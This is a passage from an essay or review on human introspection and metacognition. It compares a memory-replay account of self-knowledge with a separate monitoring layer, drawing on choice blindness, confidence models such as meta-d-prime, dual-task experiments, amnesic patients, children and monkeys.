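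The model that Bowman and colleagues built to explain the results contains a separate "meta" level, which reads out activity from late stages of visual processing and lets only one item through at a time. But like the second level in Rosenthal's theory, this level concerns the experience itself, not noticing that one is having it.

### Explaining a choice and describing a face

In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people two photographs of women and asked which they found more attractive. On some trials they used sleight of hand to give people the photograph they had rejected, then asked them to explain their choice. People missed at least about three quarters of the swaps, an effect called choice blindness. When they missed a swap, according to Dehaene, they explained the choice they hadn't made with as much detail, confidence and feeling as one they had. Some praised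 features that only the substituted face had, such as earrings.

People who justify their choice by praising earrings that the chosen face wasn't wearing are describing the photograph in their hands rather than replaying the moment of choosing. They may have lost the memory of the chosen face, or they may never have compared it with the one they were given. Either would fit the replay view, because a new face is the kind of input that disrupts a fragile visual memory. A separate state that misdescribed the choice would also produce such explanations, but they can be explained without one.

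In 2013 Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the experiment and gave people expert help in describing how they had made some of their choices. An interviewer led them back to a particular moment and asked what they saw, felt and did, without suggesting answers. People detected 80% of the swaps with this help, compared with about a third without it. Petitmengin takes the result to show that people can become aware of how they decide if they use the right method. Bitbol and Petitmengin relate this view to the idea that people experience most of their mental processes without attending to them, so a suitable method can help people reflect on the ones they missed.

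The improvement shows that the failures were not inevitable, which is evidence against a mechanism that always misdescribes choices in the same way. The improvement is weaker evidence that people gained access to their decisions, because someone who spends several minutes thinking about a face will remember it better, and remembering the face is enough to detect a swap. The interviews also lasted far longer than short-term memory holds anything without continued attention, so people must have relied largely on long-term memory.

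Putting an experience into words can also make memory of it worse. In 1990 Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler showed people a video of a bank robbery. People who then wrote a description of the robber were about 25 percentage points less likely to pick him out of a line-up than people who listed American states and their capitals instead. Schooler calls this effect verbal overshadowing. It is one source of his idea that people mistranslate non-verbal experiences when they describe them.

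Dozens of laboratories repeated the experiment in 2014. When people described the robber straight after the video and saw the line-up 20 minutes later, giving the description reduced correct choices by 4 percentage points. The reduction was 16 points when they waited 20 minutes before describing him and then saw the line-up immediately. So the effect is real, though smaller than it first seemed.

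The two versions differed not only in how fresh the experience was when people described it, but also in how long they had to recover between writing the description and seeing the line-up. The results therefore can't confirm that describing a fresh experience does little harm and describing an old one does more, which is what the replay view would suggest. The effect doesn't clearly favour a separate layer either. A verbal description is a second representation and can compete with the original memory, but people make it with the language and memory that they use for everything else.

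Twenty minutes is also far longer than short-term memory lasts. To test whether reports get worse as the memory trace fades, researchers would have to vary the delay between an experience and the question about it from a fraction of a second to perhaps ten seconds. They would also have to ask separately what was shown and what it was like to see it. If answers to both questions got worse together, that would favour replay. The timing and letter experiments came close to this design but did not vary the delay.

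### Can people be wrong about an experience they are still having?

The psychologist Russell Hurlburt has tried since the 1970s to make reports of everyday experience as accurate as possible. In his method, descriptive experience sampling, people carry a beeper that goes off at a few unpredictable moments each day. They immediately write down what they were experiencing just before the beep, and Hurlburt interviews them about these notes within a day. Unlike most probes for mind-wandering, the method gives people no list of answers to choose from. Hurlburt expects people to be poor at the task at first and to improve with practice.

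Some people who are sure they think in words find that their samples contain little or no inner speech. If the samples are correct, people can be badly wrong about their experience in general but fairly accurate about a moment that has just passed. Ericsson and Simon's account would predict this, because the general claim cannot come from short-term memory. But nobody can check the samples against the experiences, and the interview takes place hours after the short-term memory traces have gone.

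The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who published a book-length debate with Hurlburt in 2007, doubts that people are accurate even about their present experience. He notes, for example, that many people believe they see a wide area in front of them clearly, with some blurring only at the edges. They can test this by staring straight ahead and slowly bringing a playing card in from the side. Most are surprised by how close to the centre it has to come before they can tell which card it is.

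People systematically overestimate the clarity of their vision and seldom underestimate it. A fading memory trace can't explain this mistake, because the view is still there and people can study it for as long as they like. Of all the errors in this literature, this one best fits the idea of a mental state that misrepresents the experience it is about.

Schwitzgebel's example doesn't require a separate mechanism, however. People who wonder whether the edge of their view is clear usually move their eyes to check, and whatever they look at becomes clear. They could wrongly conclude that their whole view is clear and rely on that belief whenever someone asks what they see. The example therefore rules out the idea that people simply read their experience off a trace, but not the more modest view that they interpret it with concepts they have learned.

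A report can also describe an experience accurately and still be wrong about the world. Dehaene recounts a 1986 study in which Janet Metcalfe had people rate every ten seconds how close they felt to solving a puzzle. They gave higher ratings before wrong answers than before right ones. Their ratings were misleading about their progress, but they may have accurately reported how close they felt.

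## Do judgments about one's own performance use a second source of information?

Metcalfe's puzzle solvers were judging their own progress, which is a form of metacognition. Psychologists usually study metacognition with simpler tasks, such as asking someone to decide whether a cloud of dots is moving left or right, then say how sure they are. Confidence is easy to check, unlike a report of an experience, because the experimenter knows whether the answer was right.

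Confidence is only a proxy for meta-consciousness, though, because metacognition can occur without meta-consciousness, as Schooler and Rosenthal both hold. In *Behavioral and Neural Indices of Metacognitive Sensitivity in Preverbal Infants*, infants aged 12 and 18 months searched for a reward more persistently after a correct choice than after a wrong one. Rats wait longer for a reward when they have better evidence for their choice, but few people would conclude from this that rats reflect on their experience.

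Researchers can still use confidence judgments to test whether self-monitoring needs anything more than the information used for the original answer. If it does, a separate mechanism for noticing experiences would seem more plausible.

### Measuring how well confidence tracks errors

Signal detection theory treats perception as a noisy measurement. Suppose that on each trial the brain receives a number, *x*. On average, *x* is +1 for rightward motion and −1 for leftward motion, but it varies from trial to trial because of random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The person answers "right" if *x* is above zero and "left" if it is below, so they make a mistake when the noise pushes *x* to the wrong side of zero.

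The theory's measure of sensitivity is *d*′ ("d-prime"), the distance between the two averages divided by the standard deviation of the noise. Here *d*′ is 2, so someone with no preference for either answer is right about 84% of the time.

Confidence can also be based on the same number. A value of 2.5 almost certainly came from rightward motion, while 0.1 could easily have come from either direction. Someone who says "sure" only when *x* is more than 1 away from zero will therefore be correct more often when they say it than when they don't.

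Suppose Anna and Ben each judge 1,000 displays. They are equally accurate, and each says "sure" 523 times, but Ben's confidence predicts his mistakes less well than Anna's predicts hers.

| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 841 | 841 |
| "Sure" when correct | 500 (59%) | 472 (56%) |
| "Sure" when wrong | 23 (14%) | 51 (32%) |
| *d*′ | 2 | 2 |
| meta-*d*′ | 2 | 1 |

The last row shows meta-*d*′, a measure of metacognitive sensitivity that Brian Maniscalco and Hakwan Lau developed. It is the *d*′ that would make a person's confidence ratings as informative as they are if the person used all the evidence behind each choice. Anna's ratings are as informative as her evidence allows, while Ben's are only as informative as those of someone with a *d*′ of 1 who used all their evidence.

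Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, recommend dividing meta-*d*′ by *d*′, which gives 1 for Anna and 0.5 for Ben. Half of Ben's evidence is therefore missing from his confidence ratings. The ratio separates this loss from a general tendency to sound sure or unsure. A shy person, for example, might call every answer a guess while knowing which ones were good. The ratio doesn't explain the loss, though. Ben may have less evidence available when he rates his confidence, or his standard for "sure" may drift from trial to trial.

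### Three models of confidence

*Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making* (Fleming and Daw, 2017) compares three ways people could arrive at a level of confidence. To see how they differ, suppose the dots are moving right, but noise makes *x* = −0.2, so the person wrongly answers "left."

In the same-evidence model, confidence depends only on the *x* that produced the answer. With the numbers used here, the probability of being right is

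1 / (1 + e^(−2|*x*|)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.4)) ≈ 60%

This probability can never fall below 50%. If the evidence had favoured "right," the person would have said "right."

In the continued-evidence model, evidence keeps arriving after the choice. In a detailed version that Timothy Pleskac and Jerome Busemeyer proposed in 2010, the brain adds up noisy evidence until the total reaches a boundary, which triggers the answer, and then keeps adding until the person rates their confidence. If people based their confidence on the total at the boundary, as in simpler versions, they would be equally sure of every answer, because that total is always the same. The evidence added after the answer allows their confidence to vary.

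Fleming and Daw simplify this to one extra sample of evidence. If the extra sample is +1, the total becomes 0.8, which now favours "right." The probability that "left" was correct is

1 / (1 + e^(2 × 0.8)) ≈ 17%

In the second-estimate model, which Fleming and Daw call second-order, the answer comes from one sample and confidence from another, *y*. The calculation of confidence doesn't use *x* directly. It uses *y* and the answer the person gave:

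P(direction | *y*, answer) ∝ P(*y* | direction) × P(answer | *y*, direction)

The two samples can share some of their noise. In the simplest case they share none, and the second term comes from the person's usual accuracy. Someone who is correct 84% of the time has odds of about 5.3 to 1 that any given answer is correct. If this person answers "left" and *y* = +1, that sample favours "right" by e², or about 7.4 to 1. The odds that "left" was correct are then 5.3 / 7.4, or about 0.72, which is a probability of 42%.

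The person doubts the answer less here than in the continued-evidence model, because the calculation doesn't include the fact that *x* was only −0.2. Fleming and Daw compare this to judging someone else's answer when you know what they said and how reliable they usually are, but not how strong their evidence was.

| | Same evidence | Continued evidence | Second estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in "left" in the example | 60% | 17% | 42% |
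| Can people conclude that they were probably wrong? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Does giving an answer affect confidence in it? | No | No | Yes |

### How the models relate to replay and a separate layer

The same-evidence and continued-evidence models resemble the replay view. In both, people answer from a single trace and then consult it again, though in the continued-evidence model the trace has changed by then. The second-estimate model looks more like the separate-layer view, because one system estimates how well another performed.

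The match is loose because Fleming and Daw leave open where the second estimate comes from. It could come from a parallel pathway, a noisy re-reading of the original evidence, or the same brain activity at a later time. They point out that a person who has forgotten some of the evidence can use their own answer as a clue to what it was. A single fading memory trace, which a replay theorist would expect, is therefore enough for the second-estimate model to apply.

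Conversely, a separate monitor could exist without a second source of information. If it received a perfect copy of the evidence, its output would be the same as in the same-evidence model, so no behavioural experiment on confidence could reveal that it existed.

Judging one's own performance also differs in content from noticing an experience. The evidence in all three models is about the dots. The second-estimate model adds an inference about the person's own decision, but the conclusion is "that answer was probably wrong," not "I am seeing dots." Fleming's later model of awareness reports, in which the question is whether anything is present at all, comes closer to noticing an experience.

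### Catching a mistake

The simplest same-evidence model cannot fully explain how people judge their own performance, because people often know they have just made a mistake. Yeung and Summerfield (2012), in *Metacognition in human decision-making*, review research on error detection that Patrick Rabbitt began in the 1960s. People doing fast, easy tasks reliably detected and corrected their errors without feedback. They were worse at this when the stimulus had been very brief, which suggests that they normally continue to process the stimulus after responding. Rabbitt compared the evidence to votes in a committee that sometimes decides too early, but as more votes come in, "the earlier mistake will become apparent."

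Some corrections began within 10 to 20 milliseconds of the error, and people made them even when told not to. That is too little time to look back at a mistake and decide to fix it, and even attentional refreshing seems to be slower. These corrections must have been under way before the wrong response was complete.

Deliberately reporting an error is slower than correcting it, and distracting tasks disrupt it more. People sometimes fail to notice errors that they have corrected. In one kind of experiment, people have to look away from a target that suddenly appears. When they looked at it by mistake, they corrected every error but noticed only half of them.

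Recordings of brain activity show a similar split. An early signal, the error-related negativity, appears within about 100 milliseconds of a mistake and was equally strong whether or not people detected the mistake. A second signal, the error positivity, peaks 200 to 400 milliseconds later and was clear only for detected errors. Yeung and Summerfield conclude that further processing must come between correcting an error and becoming aware of it.

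In that further step, a separate monitor might register the correction, or people might attend to what they have just done. The timing of the later signal is consistent with a quick look back. Rabbitt also found that people detected fewer errors when another stimulus followed soon after their response. This suggests that detecting errors uses some of the same processes as making decisions, but a separate monitor could also be disrupted by a new stimulus.

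### Changing one's mind

People sometimes reverse a decision while they are acting on it. Arbora Resulaj and colleagues had people judge which way dots were moving and report their answer by pushing a handle towards a target about 20 centimetres away on the left or right. The dots disappeared as soon as the handle moved. On some trials people set off towards one target and then veered to the other, more often from the wrong target to the correct one than the reverse.

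Nothing new was on the screen by then, so the evidence that changed their minds must have arrived in the last moments before the movement, too late to affect their first answer. This fits the continued-evidence model well. It complicates the idea of replay, because these people were using information the brain had not yet used, rather than going back over the information that had produced their first answer.

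*Post choice information integration* (2015) found in three experiments that changing what people could see after they chose affected how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. *Metacognitive evaluation of postdecisional perceptual representations* (2024), which reports five experiments with 888 participants, found that events long after a perceptual decision could still affect confidence. The researchers concluded that people evaluate a representation of the stimulus that outlasts the decision.

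In the two online experiments of *Think twice* (Elosegi, Rahnev and Soto, 2023), people's metacognition improved when they reassessed their first confidence rating. This is easy to explain if people can consult a surviving trace again, but the extra time might also have allowed a separate monitor to finish processing.

### When confidence is better than the choice

If people base their confidence only on the evidence behind their choice, meta-*d*′ should never exceed *d*′. Fleming and Lau give the extreme case of someone who performs at chance. That person's correct answers are due to luck, so the evidence could not distinguish them from the mistakes.

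Yet Fleming and Daw say they routinely find people whose meta-*d*′ is higher than their *d*′. Maniscalco and Lau had suggested that such results might come from estimation errors. Fleming and Daw's simulations show another possible cause. When confidence is based partly on evidence that the choice did not use, the simulated person detects many of their own errors, and meta-*d*′ rises above *d*′. Fleming and Daw also cite reports of "blind insight," in which people perform at or near chance but have some idea of which answers were right.

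These results are good evidence for extra information but say little about its source. Late evidence and a parallel estimate would both raise meta-*d*′.

The opposite result, a meta-*d*′ below *d*′, is just as ambiguous. It could mean that a separate monitor is noisy, or that the trace faded before the person rated their confidence. Someone who gains late evidence but loses some of the original evidence could also end up with a meta-*d*′/*d*′ ratio near 1. *The confidence-noise confidence-boost (CNCB) model of confidence rating data* (2025) tries to estimate the losses and gains separately.

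### Does giving an answer make people better judges of it?

Unlike the other two models, the second-estimate model predicts that people's confidence will track their accuracy better when they answer before rating their confidence, because they can use their own answer as a clue. It also predicts that they will be less confident overall.

Marta Siedlecka and colleagues had tested this with anagrams. People saw a word and had to decide whether it was the solution to an anagram they had studied. Some rated their confidence after deciding, and others before. As predicted, confidence tracked accuracy better in people who decided first. They were also less confident, but not significantly so. Fleming and Daw found these results only after running their simulations, so they had not fitted the model to them. However, people who decided first also had longer to think before rating their confidence.

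Later results are mixed. Filevich, Koß and Faivre (2020), in *Response-Related Signals Increase Confidence But Not Metacognitive Performance*, found that these signals made people more confident but no better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. This matches neither effect that Fleming and Daw predicted. *Action information contributes to metacognitive decision-making* (2020) reached a more favourable conclusion. *Motor precision shapes information seeking in perceptual decisions* (2026) cites an experiment in which people were more confident, but no more accurate, when responding took more motor effort.

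Actions therefore seem to affect confidence, but they don't always make it more accurate. A person may mistake the effort of responding for a sign that they were right.

People may notice actions they never completed. Guzda, Siedlecka and Gruszka (2026), in *Cognitive Control and Metacognition*, recorded muscle activity to find partial errors, in which the muscles for the wrong response twitch before the person gives the right one. When the twitch was larger and took longer to correct, people were more confident that a partial error had occurred. The twitch provides information beyond the evidence about the stimulus. But people may feel the twitch, and could then remember it like any other recent experience.

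### Which model fits best?

Researchers can also fit the models to large sets of confidence ratings. In *How Do Humans Give Confidence?*, Shekhar and Rahnev (2023) compared 14 models on data from three experiments. People judged which of two letters was more common in a grid, which way a striped patch tilted, or which way dots were moving. Shekhar and Rahnev scored each model by how well it fitted the data, with a penalty for every adjustable parameter. The table shows how far three of the models fell behind the best one. Larger gaps mean worse scores.

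| | Letters | Tilt | Motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 59 | 20 | 45 |
| Trials per person | 3,350 | 2,800 | 1,600 |
| Same evidence | over 1,000 | over 225 | over 1,063 |
| Continued evidence (Pleskac and Busemeyer) | 374 | over 225 | over 1,063 |
| Second estimate (Fleming and Daw) | 219 | over 225 | over 1,063 |

None of the three did best. For letters and tilt, the best model used the same evidence for the choice and for confidence but let people's standards for each confidence level vary from trial to trial, especially for high confidence. Shekhar and Rahnev prefer this to adding noise to the evidence, partly because noisy evidence would require a second representation whose noise nobody can explain. For motion, the best model counted only the evidence in favour of the chosen answer.

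The researchers then built a model that combined unstable standards with the overall visibility of the stimulus. It outperformed both of the models that had previously done best. Visibility is an additional kind of information, but people could get it from the same trace as everything else.

The models' ranking also depends on how the researchers compared them. For the letters, the second-estimate model did better than Pleskac and Busemeyer's model when the researchers added up the scores. But when they allowed different people to use different models, they estimated that Pleskac and Busemeyer's model applied to 18% of people and the second-estimate model to 1% at most.

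Such comparisons have a more basic problem as a test for a separate layer. Shekhar and Rahnev simulated people who followed the second-estimate model, then tried to recover the simulation's settings from the simulated data. In all three experiments, they had trouble recovering the correlation between the two samples, which shows how separate the second estimate is. Even if the model had fit best, the data would not have shown whether people had two largely independent estimates or nearly the same one twice.

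The comparison also left out response times, which Pleskac and Busemeyer designed their model to explain. *Bayesian Confidence in Optimal Decisions* (2024) compared ten models in which a single running total produces the decision. The best ones calculated confidence from the total and the time taken to reach it, so confidence was lower after slow decisions, though not by exactly the right amount. The researchers concluded that a single total can account for confidence. Their models may need a record of elapsed time, but they don't need a second estimate of the stimulus.

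Newer models also make it harder to distinguish continued evidence from a second estimate. The model in *Gender and anxiety reveal distinct computational sources of underconfidence* (2026) allows evidence to accumulate at a different rate after the choice, and with a bias for or against the answer already given, so the brain uses the same trace but processes it differently.

### One process with two readouts

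People's confidence can change while their accuracy stays the same, even without a second source of information. In *Confidence-accuracy dissociations in perceptual decision making* (2026), Rahnev counts well over 50 studies from the last 15 years in which one condition made people more confident but no more accurate. In an experiment by Ai Koizumi and colleagues, people saw a left-tilted and a right-tilted grating on top of each other and judged which had the higher contrast. They were more confident when both gratings were strong than when both were weak, although the researchers had matched accuracy between the two conditions.

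Suppose the choice depends on the difference between two signals, while confidence depends only on the stronger one. Signals of 8 and 7 then lead to the same choice as signals of 3 and 2, by the same margin, but with much more confidence. The brain needs only one pair of signals, which it uses one way for the choice and another way for confidence. Shekhar, Fung and colleagues (2025), in *Using artificial neural networks to reveal the human confidence computation*, also concluded that confidence uses only part of the available evidence.

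This explanation doesn't cover every case. When people judged whether an array of coloured patches was redder or bluer overall, stronger but more variable colours made them less confident. Rahnev thinks several mechanisms can make confidence diverge from accuracy, and that researchers should test models by checking their predictions for new cases.

Even good evidence for a second computation would not show that people are aware of its results. The brain reacts to errors that people never notice, and a calculation about one's own reliability could also be unconscious.

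Blindsight also separates confidence from experience. Fleming and Daw note that patients may develop a "hunch" that they answered correctly while still denying that they saw anything. Their own response may have given them a clue. Such a patient could judge their answers fairly well without any visual experience to notice, through replay or otherwise.

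## Can reflection and short-term memory come apart?

We can learn little from confidence ratings about where people's self-knowledge comes from, because a single fading memory trace can produce the same ratings as a separate monitor. A more direct approach is to test people's reflection when an injury or a competing task disrupts their short-term memory. If reflection is attention to short-term memory, any such disruption should make it worse, and people whose short-term memory and attention both work should be able to reflect.

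LeDoux's theory also predicts that reflection gets worse when memory does, so finding reflection that survived the loss of short-term memory would be more informative. Finding people who could not reflect despite good memory and attention would refute only the simplest replay theory, because they might lack concepts such as *seeing* and *thinking*.

### Sorting letters while judging a pattern

Researchers can occupy short-term memory for a few seconds by giving people something else to remember. *Strategies, debates, and adversarial collaboration in working memory* describes the usual reasoning, which is that two tasks share a system if people do them worse together than separately, and rely on separate systems if they don't. But a small memory load may have no effect even on tasks that need working memory. Baddeley and Hitch found that people could hold three letters or digits in mind without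 getting worse at reasoning or comprehension.

Maniscalco and Lau (2015), in *Manipulation of working memory contents selectively impairs metacognitive sensitivity*, asked students to remember either one letter or four and to put them in alphabetical order. While the students were doing this, two noisy patches appeared for a thirtieth of a second. The students said which patch contained a striped pattern and rated their confidence from 1 to 4, then answered a question about the sorted letters. After seeing TMLS, for example, they might have to say whether T was third. (It wasn't, because the sorted string is LMST.)

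Remembering four letters made the students worse at finding the pattern. To allow for this, Maniscalco and Lau used the meta-*d*′/*d*′ ratio, which is 1 when people use all the evidence behind their answers to rate their confidence. They also separated the strings that were already nearly in order from those that needed a lot of rearranging.

| | One letter | Four letters, nearly in order | Four letters, scrambled |
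|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 (22 students) | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| Experiment 2 (29 students) | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.46 |

Holding four letters in mind did not detectably affect the ratio, but rearranging them lowered it in both experiments. The replay view relies on storage, but it may still be able to explain why holding the letters had no detectable effect. The letters were verbal and the pattern was visual, and people seem to have separate short-term stores for the two, so the letters may have left plenty of room for a visual trace.

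The effect of rearranging is consistent with replay if sorting letters takes attention away from that trace. Maniscalco and Lau reject a general shortage of attention as the explanation, because it should also have made the pattern harder to find, and scrambled strings did not have that effect. However, students could have stopped sorting to look at the patches, then resumed before they rated their confidence.

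Maniscalco and Lau suggest two other explanations. The process that reorganises letters might also re-represent sensory information so that people can evaluate it, which would be a kind of separate layer. Or both tasks might require people to apply a rule, such as a standard for what counts as "sure." Their results can't distinguish these explanations. Students also answered the questions about scrambled strings as quickly and accurately as those about the easier ones, which is odd if sorting them was so demanding.

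### Later experiments with two or three tasks

Later studies have not consistently found that extra work makes people worse judges of their own performance. Konishi, Compain and colleagues (2020), in *Resilience of perceptual metacognition in a dual-task paradigm*, showed 87 people a cloud of moving dots. In some blocks they judged either the dots' main colour or their direction, in others they judged both, and they always rated their confidence.

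People were worse at judging colour when they also had to judge direction, but their confidence did not become less informative. The estimated ratio rose from 0.69 with one task to 0.86 with two for colour, and did not change significantly for direction (0.67 with one task, 0.62 with two). Konishi and colleagues suggest that the brain registers the information needed for confidence early and that people can recover it later with little effort. A replay theorist could similarly say that a memory trace holds this information until people need it.

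The rise for colour is a reason to interpret the ratio cautiously. Konishi and colleagues cite a study in which adding noise to what people saw also raised the ratio. If doing two tasks makes perception noisier, that noise could raise the ratio and hide a real decline in self-monitoring.

The same group did find an impairment in *Multitasking costs on metacognition in a triple-task paradigm*. In that experiment, people tracked a moving dot with a mouse, classified cartoon space invaders as angry or friendly, and listened for digits that matched the one two places before. About every 15 seconds, they estimated how well they had done. Their estimates followed their actual performance less closely when they did all three tasks at once. But they may simply have remembered less of what they had done, because each estimate covered a longer period than people can easily hold in short-term memory,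 and the digit task alone required them to update that memory constantly.

Two other studies are harder to interpret. *Restricted Access to Working Memory Does Not Prevent Cumulative Score Improvement* reports that a memory load did not affect how efficiently people judged their own answers, but their judgements were rather poor even without the load, so there was little room for a decline. In the first of their two experiments, Guzda and colleagues had 66 people name the colour of a word and, on some trials, remember the position of a line. Having to remember the line lowered meta-*d*′. Whether it lowered the meta-*d*′/*d*′ ratio depended on whether the researchers included trials on which people misremembered the line's position.

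Practice may matter too. Guzda and colleagues mention a study in which people under a heavy memory load were less likely to report uncertainty, but only until they had trained on the task. This change would be surprising if reporting uncertainty always needed the memory that the load occupied.

All these experiments measured judgments of performance, not whether people noticed what they were experiencing, so they can't refute the replay view even where memory load had no effect. A more direct test would fill people's visual memory with shapes and their verbal memory with letters, then measure how often they caught their minds wandering per minute of wandering.

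Other work suggests that short-term memory helps people judge what they know. *Iconic versus working memory metacognition to evaluate the richness of perception* compared working memory with the brief, detailed store that Sperling discovered. The brief store held more items, but people's confidence tracked their accuracy better for items in working memory. The reverse may not be true, because Samaha, Barrett and colleagues (2016), in *Dissociating Perceptual Confidence from Discrimination Accuracy*, varied people's confidence in what they saw while keeping their accuracy the same, and found that confidence had no influence on working memory.

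### Occupying the ability to understand other people

People might need more than memory and attention to judge themselves. On the more modest version of the replay view, they also use concepts they apply to other people's minds. If so, a task that requires those concepts should interfere with self-judgment more than other tasks do.

Nicholson, Williams and colleagues (2020), in *Linking Metacognition and Mindreading*, tested this with students who judged which of two patches was lighter or had more dots, then said whether they were confident. Some also listened to short phrases spoken by actors and chose the word that best described the speaker's state of mind, such as "uneasy" or "provoked." The students' average meta-*d*′ was 1.76 when they only judged the patches and 1.13 when they also judged the speakers' states of mind. They judged the patches about equally well in both conditions.

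To check whether any second task would have had this effect, Nicholson and colleagues asked new participants to identify only whether the speaker was male or female. Average meta-*d*′ was 1.14 in the group that heard the original phrases and 1.43 in the group that heard sentences with the words in reverse order. Neither group had a significantly lower meta-*d*′/*d*′ ratio than the students with no second task. The researchers concluded that understanding other minds and judging one's own performance share a resource.

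The evidence for this is uneven. The ratio was clearly lower with the state-of-mind task than with the reversed sentences, but the difference from the other control group was borderline. The data were only about 1.4 times as likely if there was a real difference as if there was none. People who hear an actor say "That is horrible" may think about the speaker's feelings even when they only have to identify a voice, which could explain the weaker result. Another possible explanation is that listening to ordinary speech is distracting.

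If the conclusion is right, it counts against a mechanism that only monitors one's own mind, because working out how someone else feels should not disrupt such a mechanism. It doesn't count against higher-order states in general, because people could use the same concepts to think "she is uneasy" and "I am unsure."

### People who can hold only a word or two

Brain injuries can reduce short-term memory for much longer than an experiment can. Warrington and Shallice (1969), in *The Selective Impairment of Auditory Verbal Short-Term Memory*, described K.F., a man with damage to the left side of his brain who could reliably repeat only one or two spoken digits, letters or words. He did better when he read the items instead of hearing them, and his long-term memory was largely normal.

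Other patients have a similar problem. *Short-Term Memory and Long-Term Memory are Still Different* (Norris, 2017) describes a woman known as P.V., who could repeat only one unrelated word, but up to five words when they formed a sentence. She could also tell speech sounds apart and judge whether words rhymed, so she was not simply failing to hear the words properly. *Anatomical Modularity of Verbal Working Memory* describes J.B., a secretary who could hold two or three items but had normal speech and intelligence.

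These patients had lost only one short-term memory store. Norris notes that such patients usually have few problems with short-term memory for shapes and positions, and that another patient had the opposite pattern. J.B. could therefore still have replayed an imagined beach. If the patients had lost all of their short-term memory, the replay view would predict that they hardly ever noticed their experiences. Nothing in the descriptions suggests this, although the researchers were studying memory and language and had little reason to ask.

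Even for words, a span of one might be enough. Someone silently rehearsing an argument needs only a fragment of it to recognise what they are doing. The replay account therefore predicts a narrow impairment, in which patients like P.V. can say what they were just picturing but have trouble reporting the last few seconds of inner speech. The patient with poor visual short-term memory should show the reverse. Researchers could test this by interrupting these patients at unpredictable moments, as Hurlburt does with healthy people.

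These patients could also help test Dunne and colleagues' prediction that suppressing inner speech disrupts explicit judgments about one's own mind. *The phonological store of working memory* points out that the patients perform much like healthy people who must keep repeating a word aloud while remembering a list. The patients may therefore have lost a way of rehearsing speech rather than a store. In *A double dissociation between memory span and word processing among neurological patients*, Bormann, Seyboth and colleagues (2025) found nine patients who had short spans but could perceive, understand and produce words normally. This makes a subtle language problem a less likely explanation for short spans, but it doesn't show which kind of memory process is missing.

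Testing someone with no short-term memory at all would be more decisive. But that person might be unable to follow a question to its end, so it would be hard to find out what they had noticed.

### People who cannot form new lasting memories

Henry Molaison, long known as H.M., had nearly the opposite problem. In 1953 a surgeon removed parts of both of Molaison's temporal lobes to treat his epilepsy. Afterwards Molaison could hold a conversation and repeat a string of digits of normal or nearly normal length, but he forgot almost everything once his attention moved on.

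He could still describe his own thinking. The psychologist Brenda Milner once asked him to remember the number 584, and he kept it in mind for about 15 minutes. He explained that he remembered the 8, subtracted it from 17, the sum of the three digits, and divided the remaining 9 into 5 and 4. A minute or so later he could recall neither the number nor his method. So people can report what they are thinking without storing it in long-term memory, as long as they can keep it in mind. The replay view would predict this, but so would the view that a separate layer works from moment to moment.

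H.M. reported some of his bodily states less well. In 1985 Nancy Hebben, Suzanne Corkin and colleagues found that his ratings of hunger hardly changed after a meal. He once ate a second full dinner soon after finishing the first. Other patients with amnesia did not have this difficulty, so forgetting the first dinner can't be the whole explanation.

This could be a case of good short-term memory with poor reflection. However, the surgeon had also removed most of the amygdala on both sides, and the amygdala is involved in emotion and motivation. H.M. may have felt hungry or full without recognising it, or he may not have had the normal feelings.

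The British musician Clive Wearing developed an even more severe amnesia after a brain infection in 1985. He too had a normal short-term memory span. In his diary he repeatedly wrote that he was now awake for the first time, then crossed out earlier entries that said the same. He recognised his handwriting but denied having been conscious when he wrote them.

Wearing could evidently notice that he was conscious at that moment, but he was mistaken about the past. One explanation is that he found no memory of earlier experience and concluded that there had been none. Tomasik's discussion suggests the reverse rule, that people assume they experienced whatever they find in memory. This explanation would mean that judgments about whether one was conscious depend heavily on memory. But H.M. and most other people with amnesia don't deny having been conscious. Wearing's infection had also damaged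 other parts of his brain, which may have made him cling to an explanation that most people would reject.

### Children who say they were not thinking

Young children provide a different kind of test, because they can remember a recent event but often do not report their own thoughts. In 1995 John Flavell, Frances Green and Eleanor Flavell published experiments designed to make such reports as easy as possible. In one, an experimenter asked five-year-olds which room at home had their toothbrush in it and told them to keep the answer secret. The children then moved to another seat, and the experimenter asked whether they had been thinking in the first one.

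Many of the children said they had not been thinking. Even when children said they had, they often mentioned neither a toothbrush nor a bathroom. Children of seven and eight did better. In a later study, Flavell and colleagues asked people to sit for about 20 seconds and try not to think. Most five-year-olds said they had no thoughts during that time, while most eight-year-olds and adults said they had some.

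On one interpretation, five-year-olds remember what went through their minds but don't yet have an adult concept of thinking, so they don't recognise it as a thought. Flavell's other studies support this. Young children often deny that *someone else* is thinking, even when that person is reading or sitting quietly. Forgetting an experience of their own can't explain this mistake.

The task may also have been harder than it looks, because the children had to change seats, answer a question about a place they had just left, and decide whether they still had to keep a secret. A five-year-old might also use "thinking" only for hard problems, and remembering where a toothbrush is takes no effort. This narrow use of the word would explain why many denied thinking, but not why children who admitted it left out the topic. They may have forgotten the topic or still been keeping it secret.

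A 1998 study by David Estes suggests that the wording of the question matters. Children played a computer game in which they had to decide whether two pictures matched, which was easiest to do by imagining one of them turning. When Estes asked how they had decided, many six-year-olds and some four-year-olds said they had turned the picture in their minds. These children could report a mental process when asked how they had solved a problem rather than whether they had been thinking.

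The concept interpretation explains more of the results, particularly the mistakes about other people, but the difficulty of the task probably made five-year-olds look less capable than they are. A simple control would be to ask children to repeat the question about the toothbrush after they had changed seats. If they could repeat it but not say what they had been thinking about, short-term memory failure would be an unlikely explanation.

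Such a result would count against the idea that memory and attention are enough for reflection. A separate-layer theorist could say that the layer matures late, but a layer that monitors only the child's own mind would not explain why children also have trouble with other people's thoughts.

### Infants and monkeys

Much younger children respond sensibly to gaps in their memory. In the study of 20-month-olds described earlier, Louise Goupil, Sid Kouider and a colleague hid a toy in one of two boxes, and the children had to point to it after a delay. Children who had learned that they could ask a parent for help made fewer mistakes than those who had not. These children asked for help more often when they could not see where the toy went.

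Robert Hampton found something similar in two rhesus monkeys in 2001. A monkey saw a picture and, after a delay, usually chose whether to take a memory test. On the other trials it had to take the test. A correct answer earned a peanut, a wrong answer earned nothing, and declining the test earned a less attractive food pellet. Both monkeys were more accurate on tests they chose to take than on tests they had to take, and they declined more often when Hampton had shown them no picture. They chose before they saw the possible answers, so they can't have been reacting to their own hesitation over which answer to pick.

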